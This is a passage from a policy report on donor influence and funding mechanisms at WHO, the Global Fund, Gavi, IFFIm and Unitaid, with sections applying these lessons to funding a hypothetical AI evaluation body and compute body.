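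The clearest case of a donor changing a decision comes from the UN. In 2016, its annual list of those who commit grave violations against children in war included the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for counterterrorism and humanitarian programmes unless Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, removed the coalition. Ban removed it, then told reporters he had considered the "very real prospect" that millions of other children would suffer if countries stopped funding UN programmes.

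Ban's explanation makes this case much stronger evidence of donor influence than a suspicious pattern of grants would be. It also shows that a donor can use its funding for one programme to influence another. The list cost very little, but Ban was also responsible for the expensive relief programmes.

WHO rarely gives donors a reason to make such threats, because it avoids criticising governments in public. The International Health Regulations, the treaty on disease outbreaks, require the director-general to report on whether countries are following the rules, but WHO publishes this information without naming countries. Daugirdas thinks WHO's reliance on voluntary money may help explain this reticence. But WHO also withholds the names of countries that give it almost nothing, so it probably also wants to keep governments cooperative.

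An institution can depend on voluntary contributions and still criticise governments. In 2019, such contributions provided 63% of the UN human rights office's $179 million budget, yet its head often criticises governments by name, because that is part of the job. One former head, Zeid Ra'ad Al-Hussein, announced in 2017 that he would not seek a second term, partly because he feared he would have to mute his criticism to win votes. An official who wants to be reappointed may therefore have as much reason to be cautious as one who needs money.

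### The COVID-19 declaration

The accusation that WHO delayed its emergency declaration to keep China's voluntary contributions is harder to support than the Saudi case. Curl repeats it without offering evidence. The US health department's (HHS) *Fact Sheet* (2026) on leaving WHO also blames the organisation's handling of the pandemic and its lack of independence.

WHO's emergency committee first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided over whether the COVID-19 outbreak qualified as an international emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January. In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an inquiry requested by WHO's members, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. WHO may therefore have lost about eight days. The panel put much of the blame on the International Health Regulations, which it thought made WHO too cautious.

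China gave WHO only about $10 million in voluntary contributions for 2018–19, compared with more than $600 million from the United States. Its dues were larger, at about $76 million, but it could not withhold them for long without risking its vote. Even in 2024, China's voluntary contributions were $2.5 million, less than New Zealand's $3.1 million. WHO officials might have hoped for larger contributions later, but that is a much weaker motive than the fear of losing a major donor.

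China's control over information is a better explanation. WHO needs a government's permission to send investigators, and that government holds most of the evidence in the first weeks of an outbreak. WHO had the same problem during the 2003 SARS outbreak, when its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, complained that WHO had wanted to send experts and that China took too long to accept help. She was unusually blunt for a WHO leader, and she was within months of leaving office.

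In January 2020, WHO officials complained privately that China was not sharing enough data, while WHO praised China in public, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press. A WHO team that included American scientists visited China in February, after WHO had declared an international emergency. WHO needed data and access, so it would have had reason to stay on good terms with China even if China had given it no money.

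If WHO praised China to protect its own income, the approach was a poor one. The United States, which gave WHO far more than China did, suspended its funding later in 2020.

### What voluntary money makes possible

Polio eradication is the best argument for voluntary funding. WHO raised $1.19 billion for it in 2024–25, slightly more than the $1.15 billion it had originally expected from all its members' dues. Paying for polio eradication through dues would have roughly doubled them, and several governments objected to a 20% increase.

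Voluntary money can also arrive quickly. WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies pools flexible gifts so that WHO can respond to an outbreak, often within 24 hours, before launching an appeal. In 2024–25, the fund released $82 million for 45 emergencies. But WHO has had trouble refilling the fund. Contributions fell from $80 million in 2022 to $22 million in 2024, according to WHO. By early December 2025, that year's contributions totaled about $10.6 million, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)*. Germany gave $10.6 million in 2024 and $110,000 in 2025.

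Donors can also use earmarking to check how an organisation spends their money. In the OECD survey, governments said that the reporting and monitoring clauses in earmarked grants helped them oversee results, and those that distrusted an organisation's own controls were especially comfortable with earmarking. But the organisation's staff must then write more reports and spend more time dealing with donors.

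The Loop's *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid* (2026) describes a statistical study of UN humanitarian appeals from 2000 to 2021, which found that governments give where needs are most urgent and severe. Funding is still very uneven, however. In 2025, the appeal for Ukraine received a share of its target six times as large as the appeal for Honduras did.

Daugirdas adds that voluntary contributions can protect an organisation from members that withhold their dues. That works only if the contributions come from governments other than those withholding dues. The United States stopped paying WHO both its dues and its voluntary contributions at the same time.

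The Lowy Institute's *The donor dependency trap in multilateral finance* argues that dependence on a few governments is a deeper problem than earmarking. WHO's core contributions support this view, since they are unrestricted but would fall by two thirds if Britain stopped giving. Earmarking does separate harm, though, because WHO could not pay its staff with money that donors had reserved for something else.

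### WHO's rules on donors

WHO's strictest rules cover donors other than governments. In 2016, its members adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (FENSA), which applies to companies, foundations, charities and universities. It bars WHO from accepting money or in-kind gifts from companies for normative work, such as setting standards and writing guidelines. Companies can still pay for other activities. In 2024, the drug companies GSK, Merck & Co. and Roche gave WHO $6.0 million, $4.2 million and $3.4 million respectively, small sums compared with what governments and foundations gave.

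No similar ban applies to governments, although they have their own industries to protect. WHO's managers try not to rely on a single donor for normative projects, and its lawyers look for unacceptable conditions in funding agreements. Some governments have tried to stop WHO from using their money in countries they have sanctioned, or to require it to hire their citizens.

Outsiders cannot tell how well this screening works, because WHO publishes donors' names and the amounts they give but not the conditions they attach. Daugirdas also doubts that informal rules will last in organisations that employ so many temporary workers. New staff may not know the rules, and someone on a short contract has little reason to refuse a large grant that might cause trouble years later.

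WHO's members have more control over its budget than they used to. Since 2013, they have approved the entire budget, including the part funded by voluntary contributions, and have limited how much WHO can raise for each area of work. These limits can stop popular programmes from growing too large, but they cannot make donors fund the programmes they neglect, as the funding table shows.

Donors can also give through the WHO Foundation, a legally separate charity that raises money for WHO's work. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025) examined the foundation's disclosures from May 2020 to December 2023 and found that transparency was low and getting worse. In the last two reporting periods, most of the money came from anonymous gifts of more than $100,000. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reported in *WHO Foundation's growing 'dark money' problem raises conflict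 of interest concerns* that more than 62% of the $82 million in donations the foundation had disclosed was anonymous.

WHO Foundation's *Setting the Record Straight* replies that the foundation knows who all its donors are and screens them against FENSA's principles. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it while the names are secret. The foundation's table of gifts for 2024 lists donors who did not agree to be named as "Name withheld by request". People's Health Movement, an activist network, suspects that the technology industry's interest in digital remedies for loneliness shaped a WHO project on mental health and social connection. Outsiders cannot confirm or dismiss a suspicion like this unless they know who gave money and on what terms.

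Daugirdas suggests that organisations could adopt formal rules for gifts from governments, such as requiring a minimum number of donors for each project, limiting the share that any one donor provides and listing the conditions they will not accept. She thinks too little is known about current practice to write detailed rules yet, so she would start by requiring organisations to disclose their current practices. ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) is an example of regular disclosure to members, though Daugirdas thinks the public should see such information too.

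A limit on each donor's share would shrink a programme that already depends on one donor. Suppose WHO's HIV programme cost $100 million, with $75 million from the United States and $25 million from everyone else. If no donor could provide more than a third of the budget, WHO could accept only $12.5 million from the United States, and the programme would shrink to $37.5 million. An American exit would then remove only another $12.5 million, but the limit would already have removed $62.5 million. The rule makes more sense for a new institution, which has not yet hired staff or made commitments that rely on one donor's money.

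Formal rules have other weaknesses. Donors can express their wishes privately instead of putting them in an agreement. Organisations also compete for money, so one with strict rules may lose grants to one with looser rules. Daugirdas thinks strict rules could instead attract support by making an organisation's work more credible, but an organisation short of money may not be able to wait for that.

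### AI companies as donors to their own evaluator

Normative work is only part of what WHO does, so WHO can refuse company money for that work and still accept it for other activities. An AI evaluation and inspection body would be far less able to do this, because its main job would be setting tests and judging companies. A rule like FENSA's would prevent AI companies from supporting almost any of that work, whether with cash, free computing or borrowed staff.

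The rule would also need to cover the companies' foundations. A foundation whose wealth consists of shares in an AI company loses money if a bad evaluation lowers the share price, even if the company has no say in its grants. The same applies to large investors. If the body limits how much of its funding can come from one donor, it should count a company, its foundation and its main investors as one donor.

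Even then, Daugirdas's rules would not be enough on their own. Suppose an evaluator requires at least ten donors and accepts no more than 10% of its budget from each. Ten AI companies could fund it entirely without breaking either rule. These companies would disagree with one another about much less than the governments that give to WHO do. They might want strict tests for their rivals, but they would share an interest in keeping the tests cheap and the penalties mild.

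The evaluator would also need a limit on the industry's total contributions. With a 10% limit, the evaluator would lose at most $10 million if every company stopped giving at once. It could reserve this money for work it can do without, such as the occasional reports that Curl considers suitable for voluntary funding.

Compulsory audit fees, which Curl also proposes, would be safer than gifts because a company that disliked its results could not legally stop paying. The fee would have to be the same whether the company passed or failed, and the company should not be able to choose a different auditor. If it could, the auditor would have to please the company to keep receiving the fee, much as it would with a donor.

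Curl turns Daugirdas's list of forbidden conditions into a list of acceptable ones. In his example, a donor might restrict its money to vaccines but not to coronavirus vaccines made in its own country. An AI evaluator could similarly accept a grant to test all advanced models for their ability to help with cyberattacks. It should refuse a grant to test only the models of the donor's competitors, or one that lets the donor delay publication.

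Rules for the evaluation budget would not help much if donors had influence elsewhere in the same organisation. Saudi Arabia could put pressure on the UN over its list of violators without funding the list, by threatening to cut money for relief programmes. If one AI organisation both evaluated models and gave computing power to poor countries, a company or government that paid for the computing power could threaten to withdraw its funding over a bad evaluation. Separate organisations with separate heads would be harder to pressure in this way.

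Rules on funding cannot remove all of an AI company's influence over an evaluator, because the evaluator needs access to the company's models, records and staff. WHO similarly needed China's data and its permission to enter. A company that gave the evaluator no money could still delay access or provide less than the evaluator requested. Governments would have to make access a legal duty, and the evaluator would have to be willing to name a company that refused.

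## Replenishment rounds

In a replenishment round, an institution asks all its donors to pledge for the same fixed period, so that its voluntary income is more predictable. The Global Fund holds a round every three years and Gavi every five. Both held rounds in 2025 and fell well short of their targets.

### The Global Fund's eighth round

The Global Fund opened its eighth round in February 2025 with an investment case, a document that estimates what fighting the three diseases will cost and what donors' money could achieve. The Fund asked for $18 billion for 2026–2028.

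A host government then lobbies other governments and stages the pledging summit. The Global Fund used to rely on a single donor country for this, but in 2025 South Africa and the United Kingdom shared the job. The Fund says this made the round less dependent on one country's political calendar. It also collected pledges at conferences in Seville, New York and Berlin before the summit in Johannesburg on 21 November.

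The summit brought the total to $11.34 billion. The United States pledged $4.6 billion, down from $6 billion in the previous round. Germany pledged €1 billion, the United Kingdom £850 million and the Gates Foundation $912 million, according to the Global Fund. African countries that receive Global Fund grants pledged a combined $52 million.

Several large donors had not finished their budget decisions in time for the summit. Japan pledged ¥81 billion four days later, and the European Commission followed with €700 million. By February 2026 the total had reached $12.64 billion, and it has hardly changed since. In June, Sweden added 70 million kronor (roughly $7 million) to the 683 million it had already provided for 2026 (Global Fund, 2026). Sweden's contribution covers only one year, so even a donor in a three-year round may not promise money for all three years.

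By the end of March 2026, 37% of donors had signed contribution agreements, worth $2.8 billion in total.

The Fund divides its money among countries before all of it has arrived. At its February 2026 meeting, the board started from the announced pledges and made several adjustments, which the Global Fund's *2026–2028 Allocation Period* (2026) sets out.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced pledges | $12.643 billion |
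| Money set aside for technical assistance, and allowances for non-payment and exchange rates | −$0.588 billion |
| Unspent money from the previous period | +$0.200 billion |
| The Fund's running costs for 2027–2029 | −$0.930 billion |
| Earmarked contributions | −$0.544 billion |
| **Available for allocation** | **$10.780 billion** |
| Special priorities chosen by the board | −$0.260 billion |
| Grant money that countries will probably leave unspent | +$0.263 billion |
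| **Allocated to countries** | **$10.783 billion** |

For the last adjustment, the Fund promises 2.5% more than it has, because some countries never spend their full grants. It promised 5% more in the previous cycle, but it now expects countries to leave less money unspent.

The Global Fund divides the total among countries using a formula based mainly on disease burden and national income. Each country then applies for its share, and independent experts review the applications. In July 2026, countries were preparing their grants on a shortened timetable and with smaller allocations, according to the Global Fund (2026). Those grants will run from 2027 to 2029, so countries will still be spending the money almost five years after the Fund published its target.

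### The American ceiling

When Congress authorised American contributions to the Global Fund in 2003, it limited them to 33% of what the fund receives from all sources, so the United States can give roughly one dollar for every two from other donors. Congress has extended this limit several times.

The limit applies to the running total of contributions, so a pledge can exceed a third of a single round. The $6 billion pledge was 38% of the seventh round and the $4.6 billion pledge is 36% of the eighth. If the limit applied to each round separately, the United States could have paid only about $4.8 billion in the seventh and could pay about $4 billion in the eighth.

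A matching rule gives other donors a reason to contribute more. When the United States is near its limit, an extra $200 million from Germany or Japan allows it to give another $100 million. But if those donors withdraw $200 million, the Fund could lose $300 million.

The ceiling limits the Fund's dependence on the United States, but it is too high to make an American exit manageable. If a donor that provides a third of the money leaves, the others must raise their contributions by half to make up the loss.

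### Four rounds compared

The table gives rounded figures for the Fund's last four rounds, with the years that each allocation covered.

| Round | Target | Pledged | Share of target | Allocated to countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (2017–2019) | $13 billion | $12.9 billion | 99% | $10.3 billion |
| Sixth (2020–2022) | $14 billion | $14.0 billion | 100% | $12.7 billion |
| Seventh (2023–2025) | $18 billion | $15.7 billion | 87% | $13.1 billion, later cut |
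| Eighth (2026–2028) | $18 billion | $12.6 billion | 70% | $10.8 billion |

Pledges in the eighth round were 19% lower than in the seventh. The Fund puts the fall at 14% because it compares the new pledges with an adjusted figure for the old ones. The United States accounts for $1.4 billion of the $3 billion drop, so the other donors together cut more than it did. The Fund points out that total foreign aid from wealthy donor countries fell more steeply, by 23% between 2024 and 2025.

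### How much of a pledge arrives

The Fund defines pledge quality as the share of announced pledges it expects to have available after subtracting money set aside for other purposes and allowing for payments that may never come. It estimates pledge quality at 95% for the eighth round and 86% for the seventh.

These two figures come from different stages of their rounds. The 86% dates from September 2025, when donors had already paid most of the seventh round's money. The Fund estimated 85% for the seventh round when it was at the stage the eighth had reached, so the fair comparison is 95% with 85%. The improvement is large, but both of these figures are forecasts.

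By the end of March 2026, donors had paid $11.9 billion towards the seventh round. That was 86% of the adjusted pledges, compared with 92% for the sixth round and 95% for the fifth at the same stage. The adjusted total excludes money that the Fund doubted it would get. Donors had paid only about 76% of the $15.7 billion they announced. Payments for the eighth round started slightly faster than for the previous two, but donors had paid just 8% of the adjusted pledges by March, so it was too early to tell much.

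Slow and doubtful payments have already forced the Fund to cut grants. In mid-2025 it took back $1.43 billion from the seventh round's grants, about 11% of the original allocations, while countries were already spending them. Country allocations, originally $13.1 billion, stood at $11.9 billion afterwards. The difference is less than $1.43 billion, probably because the Fund had added other money to grants during the cycle. The Fund made this cut even though the estimate of pledge quality for the seventh round barely changed between the round's early stages and September 2025.

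The Fund has since changed its rules to make such cuts easier to manage. Its staff may now count money that a donor has not formally promised, as long as they are 90% confident of getting it, at least 90% of it is free of earmarks, and they expect a formal pledge within 90 days. In return, every allocation letter to a country includes a clause that lets the Fund take back some of the money. If pledges fail, the Fund would slow or withhold payments, then formally reduce the grants by early 2027.

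This protects the Fund's accounts by passing the risk of a broken pledge to the countries that receive the grants. A health ministry that hires nurses with the money may have to dismiss them if a donor country's parliament changes its budget. *54th Global Fund Board meeting*, an editorial by Aidspan, a watchdog that follows the Fund, warned that the burden could fall on African countries and weaken community health work.

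### Gavi's 2025 round

Gavi wanted $11.9 billion for 2026–2030. It postponed its summit from March 2025 to 25 June, in Brussels. Devex's *Gavi delays $9B replenishment event amid tough fundraising environment* noted that several global health organisations were seeking money from the same donors at the time.

Gavi announced a total of more than $9 billion, which included money left over from its COVID-19 work, according to Reuters' *Global vaccine group Gavi secures $9 billion after funding summit* (2025). New pledges were therefore lower than the total. The United States pledged nothing. The Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap* reports that the United Kingdom and Norway also gave less than before.

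Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, announced the American refusal in a video sent to the summit. He accused Gavi of neglecting vaccine safety and treating it as a public relations problem, and said the United States would return only when Gavi had "re-earned the public trust", Health Policy Watch reported. He gave no evidence. The United States had been contributing about $300 million a year, or 13% of Gavi's funding, according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*.

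In July, Gavi's board revised its plans because of a shortfall that it estimated at $3 billion. Five years of American contributions at the old rate would have covered half of that. The board slowed some vaccination programmes and asked countries to pay more of the cost, according to Gavi (2025). It kept other plans, including a new programme to protect infants against RSV, a common cause of pneumonia.

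By December, Gavi had reduced its five-year budget to $10 billion and its staff from 643 to 440. It was also cutting its funding for WHO and UNICEF by about 30%, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*. Gavi said low-income countries could keep their existing vaccines but would add new ones more slowly, while some lower-middle-income countries would lose support. The job cuts followed a year-long review of the organisation, so the failed round was probably not their only cause.

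### How the United States used its money at Gavi

The dispute continued after Kennedy's refusal because Congress approved $300 million for Gavi for each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026. CIDRAP's *US pressures Gavi to phase out use of thimerosal-containing vaccines* reports that the administration withheld the money and asked Gavi to phase out vaccines that contain thimerosal, a preservative with a small amount of mercury. Kennedy has long linked thimerosal to autism, but many studies have found no link.

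The administration was under pressure too. The money would expire on 30 September 2026 if Gavi did not receive it, and senators from both parties were demanding its release, according to CIDRAP's *US lawmakers seek answers on blocked funding for Gavi*.

On 29 July 2026, the administration said it would release the full $600 million immediately. In return, Gavi promised to "make every effort" to replace vaccines containing mercury, according to the US health department. The department also listed changes Gavi had already made at American request, including ending the purchase of COVID-19 vaccines for routine programmes and reducing its funding for partners such as WHO. The administration expects to regain its board seat and says any further money will depend on Gavi's progress.

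Gavi failed the test of independence used here, because it took a position that a large funder disliked, lost the money and recovered it only after making promises. Those promises may be a smaller concession than they appear, however. *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports Gavi's statement that it had begun supporting two of the replacement vaccines in 2023 and that a lack of money had slowed the change. The new vaccines also protect against more diseases. About 14% of Gavi's vaccines contain thimerosal, and any switch still needs the board's approval and enough supply from manufacturers.

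The administration also forbade Gavi to pass any American money to WHO. Gavi responded by paying WHO from other donors' contributions and spending the American money on vaccines. A ban like this has little effect on an organisation with several large donors, because the organisation can change which donor pays for what. The 30% cut mattered much more to WHO. Gavi described the cut as one of the trade-offs it had to make with less money, whereas the US health department presented lower funding for partners as a reform it had won, and both accounts could be true.

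Gavi's budget for 2026–2030 has since risen to $10.2 billion. By July 2026, more than a year after the summit, Gavi had secured $9.3 billion of this, but donors had signed agreements for only $2.7 billion. In June 2026, the United States had still not pledged anything for Gavi's future work, according to Reuters (2026).

### Arguments for and against replenishment

Supporters of replenishment argue that it lets institutions plan several years ahead. The Global Fund can tell a country in early 2026 roughly what it will receive until the end of 2029, which a fund that depended on annual gifts could not do. This estimate is useful, but the income depends on pledges and isn't guaranteed. The seventh round's grants lost 11% of their money partway through.

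A summit also gives governments a deadline. Ministers who might otherwise put off a decision have to announce a figure in front of other governments. The Fund found from its experience in 2025 that collecting pledges over many months helped, but only with a clear end date, because otherwise donors could keep delaying. It also worried that early pledges would reduce the pressure on donors who had not yet decided.

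The third argument is that regular rounds force an institution to justify itself. It has to explain in its investment case what earlier money achieved, and donors can give less if they are unconvinced. But elections and domestic finances can easily outweigh a good record, and many of the decisions in 2025 had little to do with performance. The Fund told donors that its work had saved 70 million lives, but most of those donors were cutting their aid budgets.

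The same pressures explain much of what critics call donor fatigue. Gavi and the Global Fund held their summits five months apart, while WHO was still seeking pledges for its investment round. All three asked many of the same governments for money. The Fund's finance committee named donor fatigue and overlapping rounds as risks, and the Fund's staff want closer coordination with Gavi. Spacing the rounds further apart would help ministers who are tired of requests, but it would not increase the money available in a year when aid falls by 23%.

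Optimistic targets do the most harm when an institution commits to spending the money before raising it. The Global Fund missed its $18 billion target for the eighth round by almost a third, but it had not yet promised the money to countries. Its board set allocations after the summit, when it had a much better idea of the total. Gavi, by contrast, had already approved a strategy that depended on $11.9 billion, and its board had to meet again to decide what to slow down. The Fund did more damage to countries when it overestimated what donors would pay in the seventh round than when it overestimated what they would pledge in the eighth.

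Critics also worry that the largest donor has too much influence just before a round, when the institution most needs a large pledge. The Gavi dispute suggests that this influence lasts much longer. The United States won its main concessions a year after the summit, by withholding money that Congress had already approved. Donors who pay in yearly instalments can threaten to stop at any point in the cycle.

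The largest donor does not always determine what the board decides. Djoko Kamgain writes in the Aidspan article *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* that the United States reportedly did not support the Global Fund board's decision on its special priorities in February 2026. The board approved it even though the United States had pledged more than a third of the round and could still have withheld most of that money.

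The Global Fund and Gavi now raise more restricted money to make up for disappointing rounds. Earmarked contributions from private donors to the Global Fund more than tripled from the seventh round to the eighth. In October 2026, its board approved a Malaria Impact Accelerator to attract further restricted contributions (Global Fund, 2026). GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, will provide up to $214 million for Gavi's malaria vaccines. Malaria programmes badly need the money. But replenishments attract donors partly because they pool contributions, and donors lose some of that benefit each time an institution sets up a separate fund for a popular cause.

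### A three-year budget for a compute body

AI can change by a factor of ten during a replenishment cycle, while health needs usually change less. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow 16-fold over a three-year cycle and about a hundredfold over a five-year cycle like Gavi's.

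Suppose a compute body has a fixed yearly budget that can buy 1% of the computing power sold at the start of a three-year cycle. The share it can buy later depends on how quickly computing power becomes cheaper. The table compares a constant price with one that halves every 18 months, a rate assumed for illustration.

| Months into the cycle | Computing power sold per quarter (start = 1) | Share it can buy at constant prices | Share it can buy if the price halves every 18 months |
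|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 9 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.71% |
| 18 | 4 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 27 | 8 | 0.13% | 0.35% |
| 36 | 16 | 0.06% | 0.25% |

Even if prices fall rapidly, the body's share drops by three quarters. To keep its share at 1%, it would need four times its original budget by the end of the cycle, or 16 times if prices didn't fall.

The effect depends on what the body does. If it gives university researchers access to computing power, falling prices let it buy four times as much with the same money, and the researchers may be satisfied. If it is meant to do research on the most advanced models, a shrinking share means it falls further behind the companies each year. By contrast, the costs of a body that monitors chips depend more on the number of chips and data centres than on their total power. If better chips accounted for half of the four doublings, the number of chips sold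 each quarter would still quadruple.

The delay before a cycle begins makes forecasting even harder. The Global Fund published its target in February 2025 for grants that start in January 2027. If a compute body followed the same timetable, quarterly sales of computing power would be more than five times as large by the time it started spending, and about 90 times as large by the end of 2029. The trend could change, too. Epoch AI estimates that growth was about sixfold a year in 2023 and is now about 2.5-fold. Over three years, sales would grow 216-fold at the 2023 rate, compared with 16-fold at the current rate. The body could not set a sensible target in its investment case with a range that wide.

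Shorter cycles would help because the body would face less growth before it could ask for more money, about 2.5-fold with a one-year cycle and about sixfold with a two-year cycle. But the Global Fund needed nine months to get from its investment case to its summit and almost three more to settle its allocations. A body with a one-year cycle would hardly finish one campaign before starting the next, and its largest donor could threaten every year to reduce its pledge.

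A better arrangement would separate the costs that change slowly from those that change quickly. Donors could pledge three years of funding for staff and offices, and set the budget for computing power each year. If they disagreed about that budget, the institution would at least keep the people who know how to use the computing power.

Donors could also put a reopening clause in their agreements, requiring them to reconsider the budget if conditions change by a stated amount. For example, they might agree to meet within three months if quarterly sales of computing power have quadrupled since they made their pledges. At the current rate, this would happen after 18 months, halfway through the cycle. The clause could also increase every pledge automatically, but finance ministries would probably insist on limiting the increase to, say, 50%. Parliaments that approve money each year could still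 refuse to pay. The donors would also need to agree on whose estimate of sales to use, since the estimate would determine how much they owe.

Reserves can solve a different part of the problem by letting the body buy computing power later, when it is cheaper. If the price halves every 18 months, $10 million held for 18 months, until the middle of the cycle, will buy twice as much as at the start. The body should therefore spread its purchases over the cycle or rent computing power, even if donors pay early. But saving money cannot preserve the body's share of total computing power, because the total grows faster than the price falls.

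The body would need a separate reserve for pledges that donors pay late. Suppose donors promise it $300 million over three years and pay at the rate of the Global Fund's seventh round. Shortly after the three years end, it would have received about $228 million, leaving it $72 million short if it had signed contracts for the full amount. The Global Fund can cover such a gap by cutting grants, but a compute body that has already spent the money on chips and electricity has no grants to cut. It could hold back about a quarter of its planned spending until the money arrives, or sign large contracts only once it has received the money to cover them.

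## Binding long-term pledges, levies and other automatic income

Donors often pay replenishment pledges late or not in full. Governments can make these pledges harder to break by signing a binding contract, committing to buy a product or dedicating a tax to an institution. Health institutions have tried all three since the mid-2000s.

### How IFFIm turns pledges into cash

Since 2006, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) has borrowed against governments' promises to Gavi. A government signs a binding agreement to pay Gavi grants on a fixed schedule, usually over 10 to 20 years. Gavi transfers the right to those payments to IFFIm. The World Bank, which manages IFFIm's finances, then sells bonds on IFFIm's behalf. When Gavi needs money for a vaccine programme, IFFIm's board approves the request and releases the cash. IFFIm repays the bonds, with interest, as the governments'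 payments arrive.

How much a pledge can support depends on its present value, which is the sum today that is worth the same as the future payments at a given interest rate. If a government pays C at the end of each year for n years and the interest rate is r, then:

PV = C × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

A pledge of $100 million a year for 20 years at 4% has a present value of about $1.36 billion. The government pays $2 billion in total, of which about $640 million is interest. The rate is realistic, since IFFIm reports that investors in its April 2026 bond earn 4.07% a year.

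IFFIm cannot spend the whole $1.36 billion at once because it limits its debt, minus the cash it holds, to a share of the pledges' present value. This limit was 76.2% at the end of 2025, according to IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*. In the example, IFFIm could spend about $1.04 billion early and would have to keep the rest as a cushion for bondholders. It must also hold enough cash to cover the next 12 months of debt payments.

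The cushion is needed partly because an unusual clause in the pledges lets donors reduce their payments if a country that Gavi supports falls into long arrears with the International Monetary Fund. The reduction equals that country's assigned weight, which is 5% for Ethiopia or Pakistan. Pearson, Clarke and colleagues (2011) explain in *Evaluation of the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)* that the clause made the pledges conditional, which helped to persuade Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, that governments could leave them out of their deficits. No country in the group was in such arrears in March 2026.

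### What the borrowing has achieved and cost

By April 2026, IFFIm had raised $11.3 billion from bonds, backed by $9.7 billion of pledges from 11 governments that will pay until 2037 (IFFIm, 2026). Gavi had received $6.6 billion, about 17% of its funding, according to its *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026). This is less than IFFIm raised because IFFIm uses some of the money from new bonds to repay old ones.

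IFFIm borrows almost as cheaply as its donors. Since 2006 it has paid an average of 0.36 percentage points above a standard short-term dollar rate, compared with 0.26 for the donor governments. That 0.1-point difference would reduce the present value in the example above by $12 million, or less than 1%.

Sceptics argue that governments should borrow the money themselves and give it to Gavi directly. Ken Lay, IFFIm's chair until the end of 2025, replied that paying up front would be cheaper for some countries but not for others (GlobalCapital, *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker*, 2026). Brazil and South Africa, for example, pay more to borrow than IFFIm does.

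In a 2011 evaluation that Gavi commissioned for IFFIm's board, Pearson and colleagues judged that the model worked and estimated benefits of at least 3.5 times the costs. But they attributed this mainly to vaccines being good value, which would also be true of vaccines bought with ordinary grants. They thought Gavi had not really needed the money so early, and that it might have done more good two or three years later, when Gavi could have spent it on newer vaccines against pneumonia and diarrhoea. They called IFFIm a "second best solution", the best being for donors to provide enough aid when countries needed it.

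The case for early money is stronger when it lowers a price. Georgina Baker, Lay's successor, told GlobalCapital that a $72 million advance for malaria vaccines had saved Gavi an estimated $90 million.

Money that Gavi spends early is not available later. In the first years, IFFIm gave Gavi 3.3 times as much as donors had paid in. By the end of 2025, that ratio had fallen to 1.1, with $6.6 billion given to Gavi and $6.0 billion received from donors. In 2025, donors paid $516 million and Gavi received $440 million. IFFIm expects to provide $1.34 billion for 2026–2030, compared with $3.3 billion in the previous five years, almost $1 billion of which was for COVID-19 vaccines. The $1.34 billion depends on about $800 million of new pledges.

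### Why donors have kept paying

No donor appears to have defaulted on an IFFIm pledge. Fitch Ratings' *International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)* (2026) mentions one payment that arrived several months late in 2019, but says donors usually resolved other delays within days.

Legal force alone cannot explain this record, because WHO's dues are also legally binding and the United States did not pay them. IFFIm's pledges are contracts under each donor's own law, and a government that broke one would also alarm bond investors, some of whom probably lend to that government too. This deterrent is limited because, according to Fitch Ratings, a missed payment would seriously breach the agreement but would not be a default on the government's own debt.

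IFFIm's record also covers only governments that were willing to sign pledges. The United States never did, partly because its budget rules would have counted the whole pledge in the year it was made. IFFIm has therefore never had to collect money from a government as hostile as the US administration that withheld Gavi's funding in 2025.

IFFIm depends most on Britain, which owes about $1.5 billion of the $3.3 billion that donors have still to pay. If Britain stopped paying, the other donors' $1.8 billion would still exceed IFFIm's net debt of $1.3 billion, so bondholders would probably be repaid. But only about $500 million, before interest, would be left for vaccines, and the other donors would not have to make up the loss.

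Long contracts also weaken parliaments' control over aid. Britain signed its first pledge in October 2006, and later governments were bound to make the payments. When a government cuts its aid budget, it has to cut programmes without such contracts. Spain kept more control by requiring its cabinet to approve each year's payment, though this makes the money slightly less certain.

Eurostat was stricter when Gordon Brown, the former British prime minister, later tried to create a similar facility for education. It required governments to count their donations when they pledged them. The education facility now uses donors' money to guarantee development bank loans instead.

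### A promise to buy vaccines

Under an advance market commitment, donors promise to buy a product if manufacturers supply it on agreed terms. In 2009, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines, which protect against a common cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received a further $3.50 for each early dose. The promise gave manufacturers a reason to build factories, and donors paid the subsidy only for vaccines that countries received.

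Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the price was too high and that the subsidy rewarded Pfizer and GSK for vaccines they had already developed for rich countries. Supporters, including the economist Michael Kremer, who helped develop the idea, reply that the aim was to expand production. They point out that pneumococcal vaccines spread through Gavi's countries faster than rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment. This is reasonable evidence that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines differed in other ways, and the comparison cannot show that a smaller subsidy would have failed. The price fell further when an Indian manufacturer offered a vaccine at $2 a dose, about a decade after the commitment began.

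### The airline ticket levy

France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and Britain founded Unitaid in 2006 to improve access to treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. That July, France began charging airline passengers between €1 for a short economy flight and €40 for a long business-class flight. Chile, South Korea and several African countries introduced similar charges.

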